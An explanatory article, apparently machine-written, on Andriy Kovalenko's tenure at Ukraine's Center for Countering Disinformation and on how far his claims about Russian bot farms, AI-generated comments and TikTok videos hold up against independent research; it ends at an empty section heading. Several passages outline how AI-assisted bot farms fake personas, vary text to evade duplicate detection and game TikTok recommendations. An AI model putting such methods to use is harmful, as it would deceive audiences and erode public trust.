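# Andriy Kovalenko on automated bot networks and AI in Russian influence operations

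## Who is Andriy Kovalenko, and from what position did he speak?

Andriy Kovalenko is a Ukrainian former journalist and a lieutenant in the armed forces who headed Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, from 26 January 2024 until 28 September 2026. In office he often spoke about Russian influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them. He described automated accounts, AI-made video, mass-produced websites and false text that chatbots pick up. His position as an official of a country at war with Russia shaped what he could know and what he had reason to say.

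### The Center

The National Security and Defense Council, where Ukraine's president and ministers coordinate security policy, decided to create the Center for Countering Disinformation on 11 March 2021. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the decision into force eight days later. In the same month, Ukraine also set up a Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security inside the culture ministry (Бережна, *Андрій Коваленко йде з посади керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*, 2026). Kovalenko never headed the ministry's center, which is easily confused with the Council's. The Council's Center was intended partly for a foreign audience from the start. On 6 April 2021, the head of the president's office, Andriy Yermak, presented it to the ambassadors of the G7 countries and the heads of the EU and NATO missions (President of Ukraine, *The Center for Countering Disinformation should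 become an international hub*, 2021).

Zelensky signed the Center's regulation on 7 May 2021. It capped the staff at 52 and put the Council's secretary in charge of the Center's general direction. The president appoints and dismisses the head on the secretary's proposal, according to Kyiv Post's *Zelensky approves regulation on center for countering disinformation*. The Center's tasks are mostly analytical. Its staff monitor the information space, assess how threats could affect state security, and send the Council analysis and proposals. They also help draft national strategy and work with civil society groups.

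The Center can publish and report violations to the Council, but it cannot fine, prosecute or sanction anyone. Andriy Shapovalov, its acting head before Kovalenko, said in December 2023 in Ukrinform's *Security official on countering disinformation* that each state body decides for itself how to respond to an incident, while the Center offers recommendations and checks whether anyone carried them out.

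In practice, a recommendation from a wartime security body can have a large effect. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reported in *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025) that the Center worked with Meta, Google and TikTok, and that its help had led to thousands of disinformation channels being blocked. In the notice, the Council does not name the channels or say who blocked them.

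Centre UA, a Ukrainian civil society organisation, objected to placing the Center under the Council as soon as Zelensky signed the regulation. It agreed that the state needed some way to coordinate its response to disinformation. But it argued that the Council is a place for the president and the cabinet to negotiate, and has no constitutional authority to make policy that belongs to a ministry. It also argued that a body that answers to the president and lies outside parliament's control could turn from countering propaganda to targeting the president's domestic opponents. Centre UA wanted the culture ministry to make the policy and an agency within the ministry to carry it out.

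That worry still applied in Kovalenko's last summer in office. Zelensky had dismissed his popular defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and protests followed. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) reported that Russian fakes exploited the quarrel. One was a fabricated video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian, about a non-existent Reuters article on an alleged plot by Zelensky to assassinate Fedorov. Kovalenko's job was to debunk such fakes, but he served at Zelensky's pleasure, so the post had a built-in conflict of interest, whether or not anyone ever exploited it.

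### His career and his departure

Kovalenko earned a degree in sociology in Kyiv and spent most of the 2010s in news. He edited the website of the television channel Espreso and later became editor-in-chief of the news site Depo.ua. After that he worked in communications for two state agencies and ran the media side of a local campaign for Servant of the People, Zelensky's party. He was already deputy head of the Center when Zelensky promoted him by decree No. 29 of 26 January 2024, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy appoints Kovalenko head of Center for Countering Disinformation at NSDC*. The news agency also calls him an information technology expert, and he spoke in that capacity at forums of a Polish institute. Still, his career was in journalism and public relations, so when he gave a number for bot activity, he was most likely passing on other people's analysis. How far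 to trust the number depends on who did that analysis.

He spoke mainly through his own Telegram channel, which Ukrainian newsrooms routinely quoted. Telegram numbered his resignation notice there as message 11,186. From January 2024 he also co-hosted "About the War", a joint project of the Center and the state news agency Ukrinform. Much of what he said had little to do with disinformation. The broadcaster 24 Канал's topic page, *Андрій Коваленко*, lists twelve stories between 13 May and 20 June 2026. They deal with the destruction of the Chongar bridge, a possible offensive from Belarus, Russia's failed spring plans and the conditions for a ceasefire. None of the headlines is about bots or AI. Audiences knew him as a war commentator with an official title, and his remarks on influence operations appeared alongside his other commentary, in the same tone.

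News of his departure broke on 17 September 2026. Sources told the media watchdog Detector Media that he had resigned because he wanted a change of direction, and that he would stay in the security sector and take charge of its "cognitive and analytical domain". Nothing links his departure to Zelensky's replacement of the commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff that July. Kovalenko confirmed the news on 28 September and thanked Zelensky for accepting his resignation. He wrote that he was still working in national security and in the "cognitive confrontation" with Russia, according to РБК-Україна's *Коваленко залишає посаду керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*. 24 Канал's *Настав час рухатися далі* (2026) reports that he also intended to keep running his personal media pages. Neither he nor the government appears to have announced a specific new post by early December 2026.

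In his farewell message he refers to "three years" at the Center, but he headed it for two years and eight months, so he was probably including his time as deputy. *Центр протидії дезинформації залишився без керівника* (Чиренко, 2026), which covers that evening, mistakenly gives his first name as Oleksandr. Oleksandr Kovalenko is a military commentator whom Ukrainian media also quote often, so a quotation from "Kovalenko" on Russian plans could come from either man.

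Anait Khoperiya became acting head of the Center on 1 October 2026. She is a lawyer who joined the Center in June 2021 as a manager for international cooperation and rose to deputy head, according to the Council's notice, *Анаїт Хоперія призначена виконувачкою обов’язків керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*. Statements the Center has made since then are hers or the institution's. Any posts by Kovalenko since 28 September are those of a former head.

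### Bots, volume, reach and effect

Strictly, a bot is a social media account run by software. People also use the word for paid human commenters and for any automated visit to a website, including visits by harmless programs such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines. These senses produce very different totals, so a percentage of "bots" means little unless it is clear which sense the speaker meant. A bot farm is a set of fake accounts that one operator runs together, using software, people or both. For instance, a few employees might write comments that a program then posts from a thousand accounts.

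Discussions of bot farms often confuse volume, reach and effect. If a farm posts 10,000 comments in a day, that is its volume. If most of those comments sit under posts that hardly anyone opens, perhaps 300 real people see one, and 300 is the reach. The effect is any change in those people's beliefs or behavior because of what they saw, and there may be none. Anyone who can collect the posts can count volume, though deciding which accounts are fake is a separate problem. Measuring reach usually takes data that only the platform holds. Effect is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with similar people who did not see the material. The 67% figure for bot comments associated with Kovalenko is a claim about volume, and even if it were exactly right, it would not establish reach or effect.

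The Center uses such terms loosely in its own publicity. In May 2025 Kovalenko said that the "total coverage" of its materials in the media had exceeded 1.7 billion. That is roughly forty times Ukraine's pre-war population, so it cannot be a count of Ukrainians and is unlikely to be a count of separate people anywhere. Presumably it adds up views, or the audiences of every outlet that carried a story, and counts the same person many times. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine published the figure without explaining what it measured.

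### What he said Russia was trying to damage

Kovalenko repeatedly describes influence operations as targeting Ukrainian morale, mobilization into the army, and Western support. The Center focused on the same targets, and some of the most useful examples come from its statements rather than his.

On morale, a headline of 28 May 2026 on his topic page at 24 Канал reports that the Center explained whom Russia meant to frighten with its talk of constant strikes on Kyiv. The headline links the threats to a Russian wish for negotiations. The strikes were real, and the case illustrates that an influence operation doesn't need to rest on a false statement, because a threat that might well come true can wear people down more than an invented one.

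Under mobilization, each person decides whether to register, report or hide. The Center attributed rumors that Ukraine would draft women to Russian fakes. Such rumors can spread without software, because people who are frightened for their families will pass them on. Kovalenko's own remarks on the subject dealt largely with TikTok.

In September 2026, the Center warned on its English-language site of manipulative material in European countries, particularly Czechia and Slovakia, that aimed to improve Russia's image (Slychko, 2026, *Hidden whitewashing of russia*). The warning is relevant to Western support because voters in both countries, which are EU members on or near Ukraine's border, have a say in how much help Ukraine gets.

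People outside the Center describe Russian aims somewhat differently. Alyona Hurkivska, a political scientist at the Kuras Institute in Kyiv, told Fornusek that Russia aims less to convince anyone of a particular claim than to undermine trust in politicians, institutions and the democratic process. On her account, Russian outlets are not making a mistake when they present the same protest both as a Western-run farce and as proof that Ukrainians are tired of the war. That aim also makes success harder to measure. A survey can show whether people believe a specific rumor, but a slow loss of trust has many causes, and most of those in a country at war are something other than Russian posts.

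### Why his statements need checking, and why they are worth having

The Center is a party to the war and does not claim to be neutral. In his farewell message, Kovalenko listed among its achievements more media products for countering disinformation and shaping a Ukrainian agenda. These are legitimate aims for a state under attack, but they mean that the same office both measured the threat and campaigned against it. Such an office has reasons to report a large threat, which would justify its budget, keep foreign partners attentive, and offer a comfortable explanation for public anger that may have good domestic causes.

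In a May 2025 account, the Council credited the Center with identifying 21,335 "information threats" in a little over four years, or about fourteen a day, but did not define a threat. The term could cover a single false post, a campaign of ten thousand posts, or each copy of a post counted separately. Without a rule for counting, nobody can repeat the count or tell whether things got better or worse from one year to the next. The Center's numbers may be right, but outsiders usually can't verify them from the numbers alone.

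However, the Center's regulation allows it to obtain information from law-enforcement and intelligence bodies, according to НАВС's *Про Центр протидії дезінформації* (2021), a summary from Ukraine's National Academy of Internal Affairs. By 2025 the Center reported working with all of the country's special services and exchanging information with 65 institutions, including NATO. A service that has raided a bot farm or intercepted a message may know who paid and what the instructions were, while an academic studying posts from outside sees only the accounts and the text. Kovalenko could have based a remark on such knowledge and been unable to say so. A reader cannot tell from a Telegram post whether a remark rests on an intercept or on nothing.

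But much of what the Center watches is public. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2023) reported that in December 2023 the Center's analysts were following more than 150 foreign internet resources every day, over 100 YouTube channels and about 500 Telegram channels. Independent researchers can check the Center's findings against the same sources. Назарчук, in *Протидія Російській дезінформації та пропаганді в українському інформаційному просторі*, studied the Center's website and credited it with a significant contribution to research on propaganda techniques. The Center does seem most reliable on that subject. When Kovalenko said that a certain fake existed or that a certain method was in use, he was often describing something others could check. His totals and percentages deserve much less trust, and his statements about what Russia had achieved deserve the least.

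### The list of 2022

In July 2022, before Kovalenko ran it, the Center made what its critics consider its best-known misjudgment. It published a list of public figures, many of them foreigners, who in its view promoted narratives consistent with Russian propaganda. The list included the American politicians Rand Paul and Tulsi Gabbard, the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the political scientist John Mearsheimer.

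Greenwald called the list "McCarthyite idiocy", and several others on it rejected the accusation. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, said the list appeared to be an attempt to discredit and silence Western analysts who disagreed with the Ukrainian government, and that it departed from the democratic values Ukraine was defending. Peter Goettler of the libertarian Cato Institute, whose colleague Doug Bandow was on the list, thought it unwise for any government to set up an office to separate truth from disinformation, because the office may attack opinions that the government dislikes. He asked Kyiv to withdraw the accusations and apologize.

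The critics have a strong point about the Center's test. An argument's resemblance to a Russian one doesn't show whether it is true, or whether the person making it has any link to Russia. Someone may oppose arms deliveries for reasons unrelated to Moscow, and Moscow will quote them anyway. In the Center's defense, a country under invasion has an interest in knowing which foreign voices Russian media amplify. That would justify keeping such a record, but hardly publishing it as a list of names.

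A public reply from the Center to the substance of the criticism is hard to find. It removed the list from its website, though an archived copy survives, and posted an updated one on 3 October 2022, which suggests that it stood by the practice. Shapovalov was acting head throughout. If Kovalenko's "three years" are roughly accurate, he joined around the autumn of 2023, about a year after the second list appeared. He inherited the Center's monitoring work. In December 2023, a month before his promotion, its analysts were following the activities of 812 "speakers" and almost 300 organisations.

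## How many comments on Telegram and X come from Russian bots, and how can anyone tell?

In a December 2025 broadcast, Kovalenko said that Russian bot farms produced more than 67% of the comments under Ukrainian Telegram channels with a million or more subscribers. The published account of his remarks does not explain how he got this figure. Outside researchers have counted such comments in other Telegram channels and on YouTube, and found shares from zero to about 9%. None of them measured the channels he meant during the same period, so the true share there is unknown. He gave no percentage for X in the broadcast.

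### One remark in three versions

Kovalenko was speaking on the telethon, the news broadcast that Ukrainian television channels have shared since the invasion. Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025) appears to be the only readily available report of what he said, and it gives three versions of the claim. A bullet point in the body limits the 67% to "million-plus publics", meaning the largest channels. The opening paragraphs apply the figure to Ukrainian Telegram channels in general. The headline says that AI generated 67% of comments in "the Ukrainian segment".

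The headline therefore changes both which comments he was talking about and who or what wrote them. "From a bot farm" and "written by AI" are different categories, because a bot farm can post text that its employees typed, and an ordinary Ukrainian can ask a chatbot to tidy up a comment. The narrow version is probably closest to what he said, since a reporter is more likely to omit a qualification than to invent one. But the English text twice mistakenly calls his Center "AntAC", the usual short name of an unrelated anti-corruption group, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

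Readers can't check even the narrow version, because it doesn't specify which channels and weeks it covers, how the Center identified bots, or whether it counted comments that moderators later deleted. According to the same report, the share had doubled since 2024, which confirmed that Russia was using more AI. More AI use could explain the doubling, but so could more accounts, laxer moderation, a different set of channels or a detector that flagged comments more readily.

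### His claims about cost, China and money

Kovalenko also said that AI makes bot farms much cheaper to run and easier to expand, and predicted that the problem would get worse. Komersant Ukrainian reports no evidence from him for this, but it is the best supported of his secondary claims. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, quoted a report by the EU's diplomatic service that concluded Russian and Chinese actors use AI to produce more content "with fewer resources".

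He also said that Russia was developing its own AI tools, closed to the public, "probably with the support of China". The "probably" suggests an inference, and he gave no document, company or intercept to support it. The EU's finding doesn't support it either, because the EU named Russian and Chinese actors side by side without saying that they build anything together. He may have had intelligence he couldn't share, but on the public record the Chinese link is a guess by a well-placed official.

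The claim about money is vaguer still. Komersant Ukrainian's report opens with the claim that Russia spends "billions of dollars annually" on propaganda and disinformation. RBC-Ukraine's *'Revolution bubble' for Ukraine didn't work* (2026) quotes Kovalenko as saying "billions every year", with no currency or source. Spending on "propaganda" could include state television, so even a firm total would reveal little about bots. In the same February remarks, Kovalenko said that many Russian bot farms had been "simply blocked" over the winter and that the billions had bought Russia no advantage. Two months earlier, he had described comment sections where bot farms produced two comments for every one from a real person. The two statements are compatible, since bots can post many comments without having much effect.

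### How an AI-assisted bot farm works

The best-documented early example is Meliorator, a software package behind a Russian network that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands disrupted in July 2024. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes its parts. A deputy editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT organized the work, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up a private organization to manage it. In outline, the process went like this:

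1. The operators acquired infrastructure. The FSB bought it in April 2022, including internet domains based in the United States.
2. Software invented people. An open-source tool called Faker supplied photos and brief biographical details, and a web crawler gathered material to make some of the personas more convincing. Many posed as Americans.
3. The personas posted. Some could produce messages suited to the supposed interests of the fake person, while others repeated and promoted what fellow bots had written.
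4. Code on the domains deceived X into treating the accounts as human.

The network had over 1,000 fake profiles, mostly on X, and its developers meant to extend it to other platforms. Some steps did not need AI, such as generating made-up data with Faker, an ordinary programming library.

Comment networks on Telegram have since added a step that matches comments to the news. dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans*, which summarizes a study by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, explains that a program watches for new posts, picks the topic on a prepared list that best fits each one, and has the bots publish comments adapted to it. The system needs little human work once it is running. The matching is the hard part, and it sometimes fails. More than a dozen bot comments under a post about rain in a Moldovan city blamed President Maia Sandu for ruining the weather.

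AI rewriting also removes the easiest clue, the same sentence posted under many names, because a language model can turn one message into hundreds of variants. During Moldova's elections in 2025, 95% of the bot comments were unique, according to research by the Ukrainian company OpenMinds cited in CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (2025). Researchers who rely on repeated text will miss more bots than they used to, and if they loosen their criteria to compensate, they will start to flag real people.

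### What a share of comments can hide

A small number of very active bots could write 67% of a channel's comments, so Kovalenko's figure is possible even if far fewer than two thirds of the commenters are fake. Suppose a channel has 1,000 commenters, of whom 950 are people who write one comment a day and 50 are bots that write 40 each. The bots would write 2,000 of the day's 2,950 comments, or about 68%, while making up 5% of the accounts.

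Errors in detection matter as much as posting rates. Let *p* be the true share of comments that come from bots, *s* the share of bot comments that a detector catches, and *f* the share of human comments that it wrongly flags. The share it reports is then

observed = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of bot comments but also flags 40% of human ones. If it flags 67% of all comments, then 0.67 = 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that come from bots, so *p* is 0.54. Out of 1,000 comments, the detector flags 486 of the 540 from bots and 184 of the 460 from humans, for a total of 670.

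A false alarm rate of 40% is high, though in wartime many real people are angry, anonymous and repetitive. But the claimed doubling gives Kovalenko some support. If the share doubled to 67%, the 2024 figure was about 33%, which is too low for a detector that flags 40% of human comments. If the Center used one detector with unchanged error rates in both years, its false alarm rate was at most about a third, and the true share in 2025 was at least half. The public record doesn't show whether the Center changed its method between the two readings. If it did, this argument fails and the doubling itself may be an artifact.

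### What independent researchers counted

The closest study in time and method is *Digital occupation*, published in 2025 by OpenMinds and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The researchers collected 2.9 million comments posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 110 Telegram channels serving mainly the occupied parts of Ukraine. They attributed 96,684 of these comments (3.3%) to 3,634 accounts that behaved like bots.

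They looked first for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated the same text, especially text that other accounts also used. They also found clues in the profiles, which rarely had photos. The display names changed while the handles stayed the same, and many handles were random strings of Latin letters. One account wrote 1,391 comments on 11 May 2024, one every 36 seconds for 14 hours. Timing didn't help identify the bots, because they posted at roughly the same times of day as people.

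The researchers then followed the accounts into more channels and found 316,790 bot comments in channels tied to the occupied territories. Only about a third were unique. This larger total can't be used to calculate what share of all comments came from bots, because the team gathered the comments by tracking accounts it had already classed as bots. The study's accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1 measures how well a separate program sorted comments into pro-Russian and other, not how well the study detected bots.

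The study identified 69 themes. Criticism of Zelensky and the Ukrainian leadership was by far the largest, with 48,044 comments. Many other comments praised daily life under occupation, such as repairs to the water supply (9,591 comments) and new transport links (9,226). The accounts pushed pro-Russian messages almost twice as often in channels in the occupied territories as in the other channels where they were active, most of which were based in Russia. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to make support for the occupation look like the local consensus.

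None of this can confirm or refute the 67%. The channels served people in areas under Russian control, where administrators have little reason to delete praise of Russia, while Kovalenko was describing the biggest channels in Ukraine. The data also end eight months before he spoke. The method finds conspicuous accounts, so 3.3% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Still, OpenMinds works with over 30 governments and organizations, including Ukraine's government, so it has no obvious motive to understate the threat.

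An older count, in *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2025), does include very large channels. The researchers recorded messages live for two months in autumn 2023, so they captured comments before moderators removed them. Propaganda accounts wrote between 0% and 5.4% of the messages, depending on the channel. In the three channels with more than a million subscribers, two Russian and one Belarusian, the shares were 4.6%, 2.2% and 1.3%. When choosing channels in July 2023, the researchers also searched the top Ukrainian ones and found no Russian-speaking channel with such activity. They declined to call the accounts bots because they had no proof of automation. They also found a smaller network spreading pro-Ukrainian propaganda.

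DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024) reports over 580,000 suspicious comments from October and November 2024 but doesn't give the total number of comments for comparison. The accounts seemed most active in channels that already leaned toward Russia. One sentence about Zelensky's love of money appeared 34 times across pro-Russian channels and in only one Ukrainian channel, that of the news agency Unian, where someone had deleted it. But bots also wrote in Ukrainian under posts by Ukrainian media and politicians, so Ukrainian audiences were a target too.

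The nearest thing to an independent count for big Ukrainian channels is of YouTube comments. *Фабрика суспільної думки* (2026), by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, covers 94 million comments on 116 channels during the full-scale war. Some 42,000 bots wrote over 8 million of them, or about 8.5%. Texty uses the strict definition of a bot, so the count excludes paid humans. Bots commented under most of the videos studied and tended to be the first to comment on news videos. A viewer who reads only the earliest comments might well see a higher share from bots than 8.5%.

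The 67% could be right, since Telegram is moderated differently from YouTube and an average over several years could hide a steep rise in 2025. But it is about eight times the highest of these overall counts, and an official who reports such an outlier should explain to the public how he got it. The Center may have used a broader definition that included paid commenters and anyone repeating Russian talking points, which would raise the share a great deal even if the number of bots stayed the same.

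### The Yandex strikes of October 2026

Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine, in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. In Warsaw on 12 October, two weeks after Kovalenko left office, Ukraine's President Zelensky said that social media had become "a little easier to breathe" on, with less hate "because there were fewer bots", Allnutt reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (2026). Outsiders could check this claim. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, Vivdych reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (2026). Kovalenko does not appear to have commented publicly on the episode.

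The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites. The chart showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to roughly 0.4% of its recent peak. The Ukrainian site InternetUA said this meant a sharp drop in activity by bots that spread disinformation.

Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic from Russian Federation* defines bot traffic as HTTP requests that programs send to websites. Search engine crawlers send enormous numbers of them. InternetUA itself noted that bots accounted for 99.6% of requests from Yandex's main network, as one would expect of a network full of crawlers. When the data centers lost power or caught fire, the crawling stopped. The chart did not measure comments, so it could not show whether an account on X or Telegram had stopped posting.

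Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) makes the same distinction between search crawling, which stopped, and malicious bots, which moved to other networks. "Malicious" presumably refers here to programs that attack or scrape websites, so even this finding is little evidence about propaganda accounts. A second chart, which supposedly showed a 56% drop in online activity around Germany's far-right AfD party, was even weaker evidence. Texty questioned both charts on the day of Zelensky's speech and said one had no source.

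Researchers who monitor the accounts directly had better evidence. The Ukrainian monitoring company LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks kept their weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One of those networks was promoting a fake Ukrinform site about mobilization. Experts consulted by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said the available data did not show a decline in Russian disinformation (ta3, 2026, *Prišiel Kremeľ o armádu internetových botov?*).

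Two later reports suggest the opposite. *Los bots rusos caen un 84 % tras ataques a Yandex* (Luis A., 2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, describes an investigation that found an 84% fall in suspicious accounts, followed by a recovery within days. The article is secondhand, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the steady networks LetsData found, unless the investigation and LetsData were watching different accounts.

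The other is more careful. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian research group CAT-UA found pro-Kremlin messaging fell on both 8 and 11 October for three of the five topics it tracked. Strikes halted two of the data centers on those days. This could be a real but brief disruption, since some operators may have rented Yandex servers. It could also be noise, because if each topic were as likely to rise as to fall on any given day, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten. Also, 11 October was a Sunday, when networks with a weekly rhythm may post less.

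## What did he say about TikTok, morale and mobilization?

Kovalenko called removing individual TikTok accounts "treating symptoms, not the disease" and said the platform itself should be able to tell disinformation from legitimate content, according to Meduza's *The platform where bot farms are still effective*, a summary of reporting by Ukrainska Pravda. He and his Center also described AI-made videos that they said were meant to demoralize soldiers and turn people against mobilization. Journalists and researchers have confirmed that such videos exist and that some drew millions of views, but nobody appears to have measured their effect on enlistment.

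### Removing accounts

Kovalenko told Bloomberg in May 2024 that "Russia is dominating us on TikTok due to the scale" of its operation, according to Fornusek's *Bloomberg: Russia uses TikTok content to undermine Ukrainian leadership*. A month earlier, the Center had reported that several dozen channels were blocked, presumably by TikTok at the Center's request. Some were linked to real people, including an anti-vaccine activist, a pro-Russian journalist and a jailed member of parliament awaiting trial for treason.

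The former member of parliament Ihor Mosiychuk illustrates what Kovalenko meant by symptoms. His account had 300,000 followers when the Center flagged it as a source of Russian propaganda and it came down. By September 2024 he was on his ninth account. The case also exposes a difficulty with Kovalenko's remedy, because he wanted a private company to decide that a Ukrainian politician's opinions amount to enemy propaganda. That is a political judgment, unlike looking for signs of automation, which software can do.

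Later in 2024 he said that Russia had lost more than 2,600 TikTok channels since the spring and still ran thousands, according to UNN's *TikTok deletes over 2600 Russian propaganda channels*. In early 2025 he said Russia had increased its capacity to create pages fivefold, but he gave no starting figure. He still told Murashko, in *Ukraine has constant communication with TikTok*, that "everything is fine with TikTok" and that it responded faster than any other social network. His remaining complaint was that Russia attached the same sets of hashtags to its videos and TikTok did not block by hashtag. Komersant Ukrainian reported that by December 2025 he thought the situation had improved somewhat because TikTok had started using AI to filter content by keyword, which is close to what he had asked for.

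Such filters block content indiscriminately. One of the most-watched videos under the Ukrainian hashtag for "mobilization" came from a serving colonel who says he joined TikTok to counter Russian propaganda, and blocking the hashtag would have removed his video too.

An experiment from the same autumn supports his remark about symptoms more than his praise. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake likes, comments, views and followers for their own posts on seven platforms. Five weeks later, TikTok had removed 4% of the fake accounts they identified, the lowest share of the seven platforms, which averaged about 50%. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity on those posts but not on the others. The posts were non-political,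 so the experiment did not test the keyword filter on war content.

### How a bot farm makes a video popular

The fullest description of the method comes from Ukrainska Pravda, as summarized by Meduza, and not from Kovalenko:

1. The operators set up a network of accounts with few followers and little profile information.
2. They make an emotional video from real footage or with AI.
3. Hundreds of the accounts post the same video within a day.
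4. Bots like it, comment on it and play it to the end.
5. TikTok's recommendation system counts this activity as popularity and shows the video to more people.

The method works because TikTok will recommend a video from an account nobody follows. AI makes the second step cheaper, but the other steps would work without it.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues confirmed that parts of this are easy. They could register TikTok accounts automatically without solving a CAPTCHA, the usual test for distinguishing people from bots, and most of the fake engagement they bought arrived within two days. They did not measure whether TikTok then recommended the posts to more real users, so the evidence for that last step is still Ukrainska Pravda's account.

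The Center described a slower method that begins before Christmas and New Year, when new accounts post cozy AI-made clips of family feasts, children and animals. Once they have an audience, they start posting against mobilization (UNN's *Holiday AI content as an influence tool*). Detector Media found an account with a similar history. Its first six videos were neutral, and every later one was about unlawful or forceful conscription.

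### Invented passers-by, soldiers and children

Kovalenko himself said in December 2025 that Russia's AI videos mainly targeted the army and simulated discontent or crises among the troops. The more detailed descriptions below come from the Center.

In one type of clip, an interviewer stops "ordinary Ukrainians" in the street and asks about the war. All of them are pessimistic, calling the war senseless, opposing mobilization and accusing the government of blocking peace. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos* reported that the Center said the aim was to make Ukrainians less willing to resist by promoting "peace at any cost". The Center also said detection tools had confirmed the clips were entirely AI-generated.

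In December 2025 the Center reported a wave of videos in which invented soldiers, speaking as if from the front, described collapsing defenses, Russian troops on the flanks and indifferent commanders. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025), the Center said the videos were meant to make real soldiers lose trust in their units and civilians doubt that service was worthwhile. Similar videos appeared in March 2025, during the Ukrainian withdrawal from Russia's Kursk region, in which AI-generated soldiers recorded their "last words" and said their commanders had abandoned them. Ukrainska Pravda reported that those videos had millions of views.

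Videos of AI-generated children became a specialty in spring 2026. Most of the children are of preschool age and cry because their father is at war or dead. The Center said the aim was to make soldiers feel guilty for "leaving their families", and that the accounts belonged to a coordinated anonymous network (UNN's *Russia scales up distribution of AI-generated manipulative videos featuring children on TikTok*).

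Some of this work is careless enough that many Ukrainians would notice the errors within a sentence or two. On 23 September 2026, days before Kovalenko left office, the Center described an AI-made "Ukrainian blogger" whose Ukrainian copied Russian news word for word. He spoke of Russia "liberating" towns and used place names that Ukraine had dropped, according to Ukrinform's *РФ активізує в TikTok ШІ-кампанію, спрямовану на залякування та деморалізацію українців*.

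In an article on AI copies of well-known journalists, InternetUA reported the Center's statement that TikTok removed over 90 fake videos and 20 accounts in October 2026. In November TikTok introduced a tool to detect deepfakes of public figures (Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026)). The tool may help the journalists, but one that looks for known faces would presumably miss an invented soldier or child.

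### What others found

In November 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* examined a video in which a weeping man in uniform says he is 23, has been mobilized and is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a town on the front line. His story is false, because Ukraine's minimum age for mobilization is 25. Hive Moderation, an AI detection tool, classed both the sound and the picture as the output of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and several videos in the campaign carried Sora's watermark. None of this identifies who made the video. The Center added that the face belonged to a Russian citizen but gave no details. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of who the makers were.

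In the summer of 2024, Texty uncovered an older network of over 2,000 fake accounts. They had names like "I love Ukraine" and spread anti-mobilization videos under a hashtag meaning "this is not my Ukraine". Euromaidan Press' *Massive Russian TikTok bot network launches blitzkrieg on Ukrainian mobilization* reports that Texty linked the network to promoters of online casinos in Russia because some accounts still mentioned a gambling channel in their descriptions. The operators rotated the videos or laid faint images over them to get past TikTok's filters. One Texty journalist found all the accounts in a day.

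The hashtag reached TikTok's top three in Ukraine, with 41,000 posts and 10 million views in a week. That is only about 240 views per post, and Texty called the videos "not very viral". Texty was more worried that real users would adopt the hashtag. Ukrainian agencies got the network blocked after Texty published its findings, according to its follow-up, *TikTok says it counteracts disinformation but limits the ability to research*. Those 2,000 accounts may make up much of the 2,600 removals Kovalenko later announced.

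On 9 and 10 September 2025, the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organization, searched popular hashtags for Ukraine and Ukrainian news and found 30 misleading videos, 17 of which it classed as fake and 13 as manipulative. The result shows that such material was easy to find, but the institute did not say how many videos it had looked at, so we can't tell how common it was.

DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* (2023), a joint investigation with BBC Verify, described videos in at least seven languages that accused Oleksii Reznikov of buying luxury mansions and cars. Andreikovets, in *Investigation*, reported that the operation had almost 13,000 accounts, and EU DisinfoLab (2024) wrote that TikTok confirmed both its scale and its Russian origin. Its main theme was corruption, not the draft. The Boston Globe (2024)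 reported that when TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would report removals of influence operations separately, one of the largest networks it had taken down that year was pro-Ukrainian.

TikTok's later figures are less useful here. The company says in its *Report March 2026* (2026) that it removed more than 98% of videos that broke its integrity rules before anyone reported them. That figure is worldwide and covers only videos that TikTok judged to be violations, so it leaves out any fakes the company missed. A recent total for removed networks aimed at Ukraine is hard to find.

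### Do the videos weaken mobilization?

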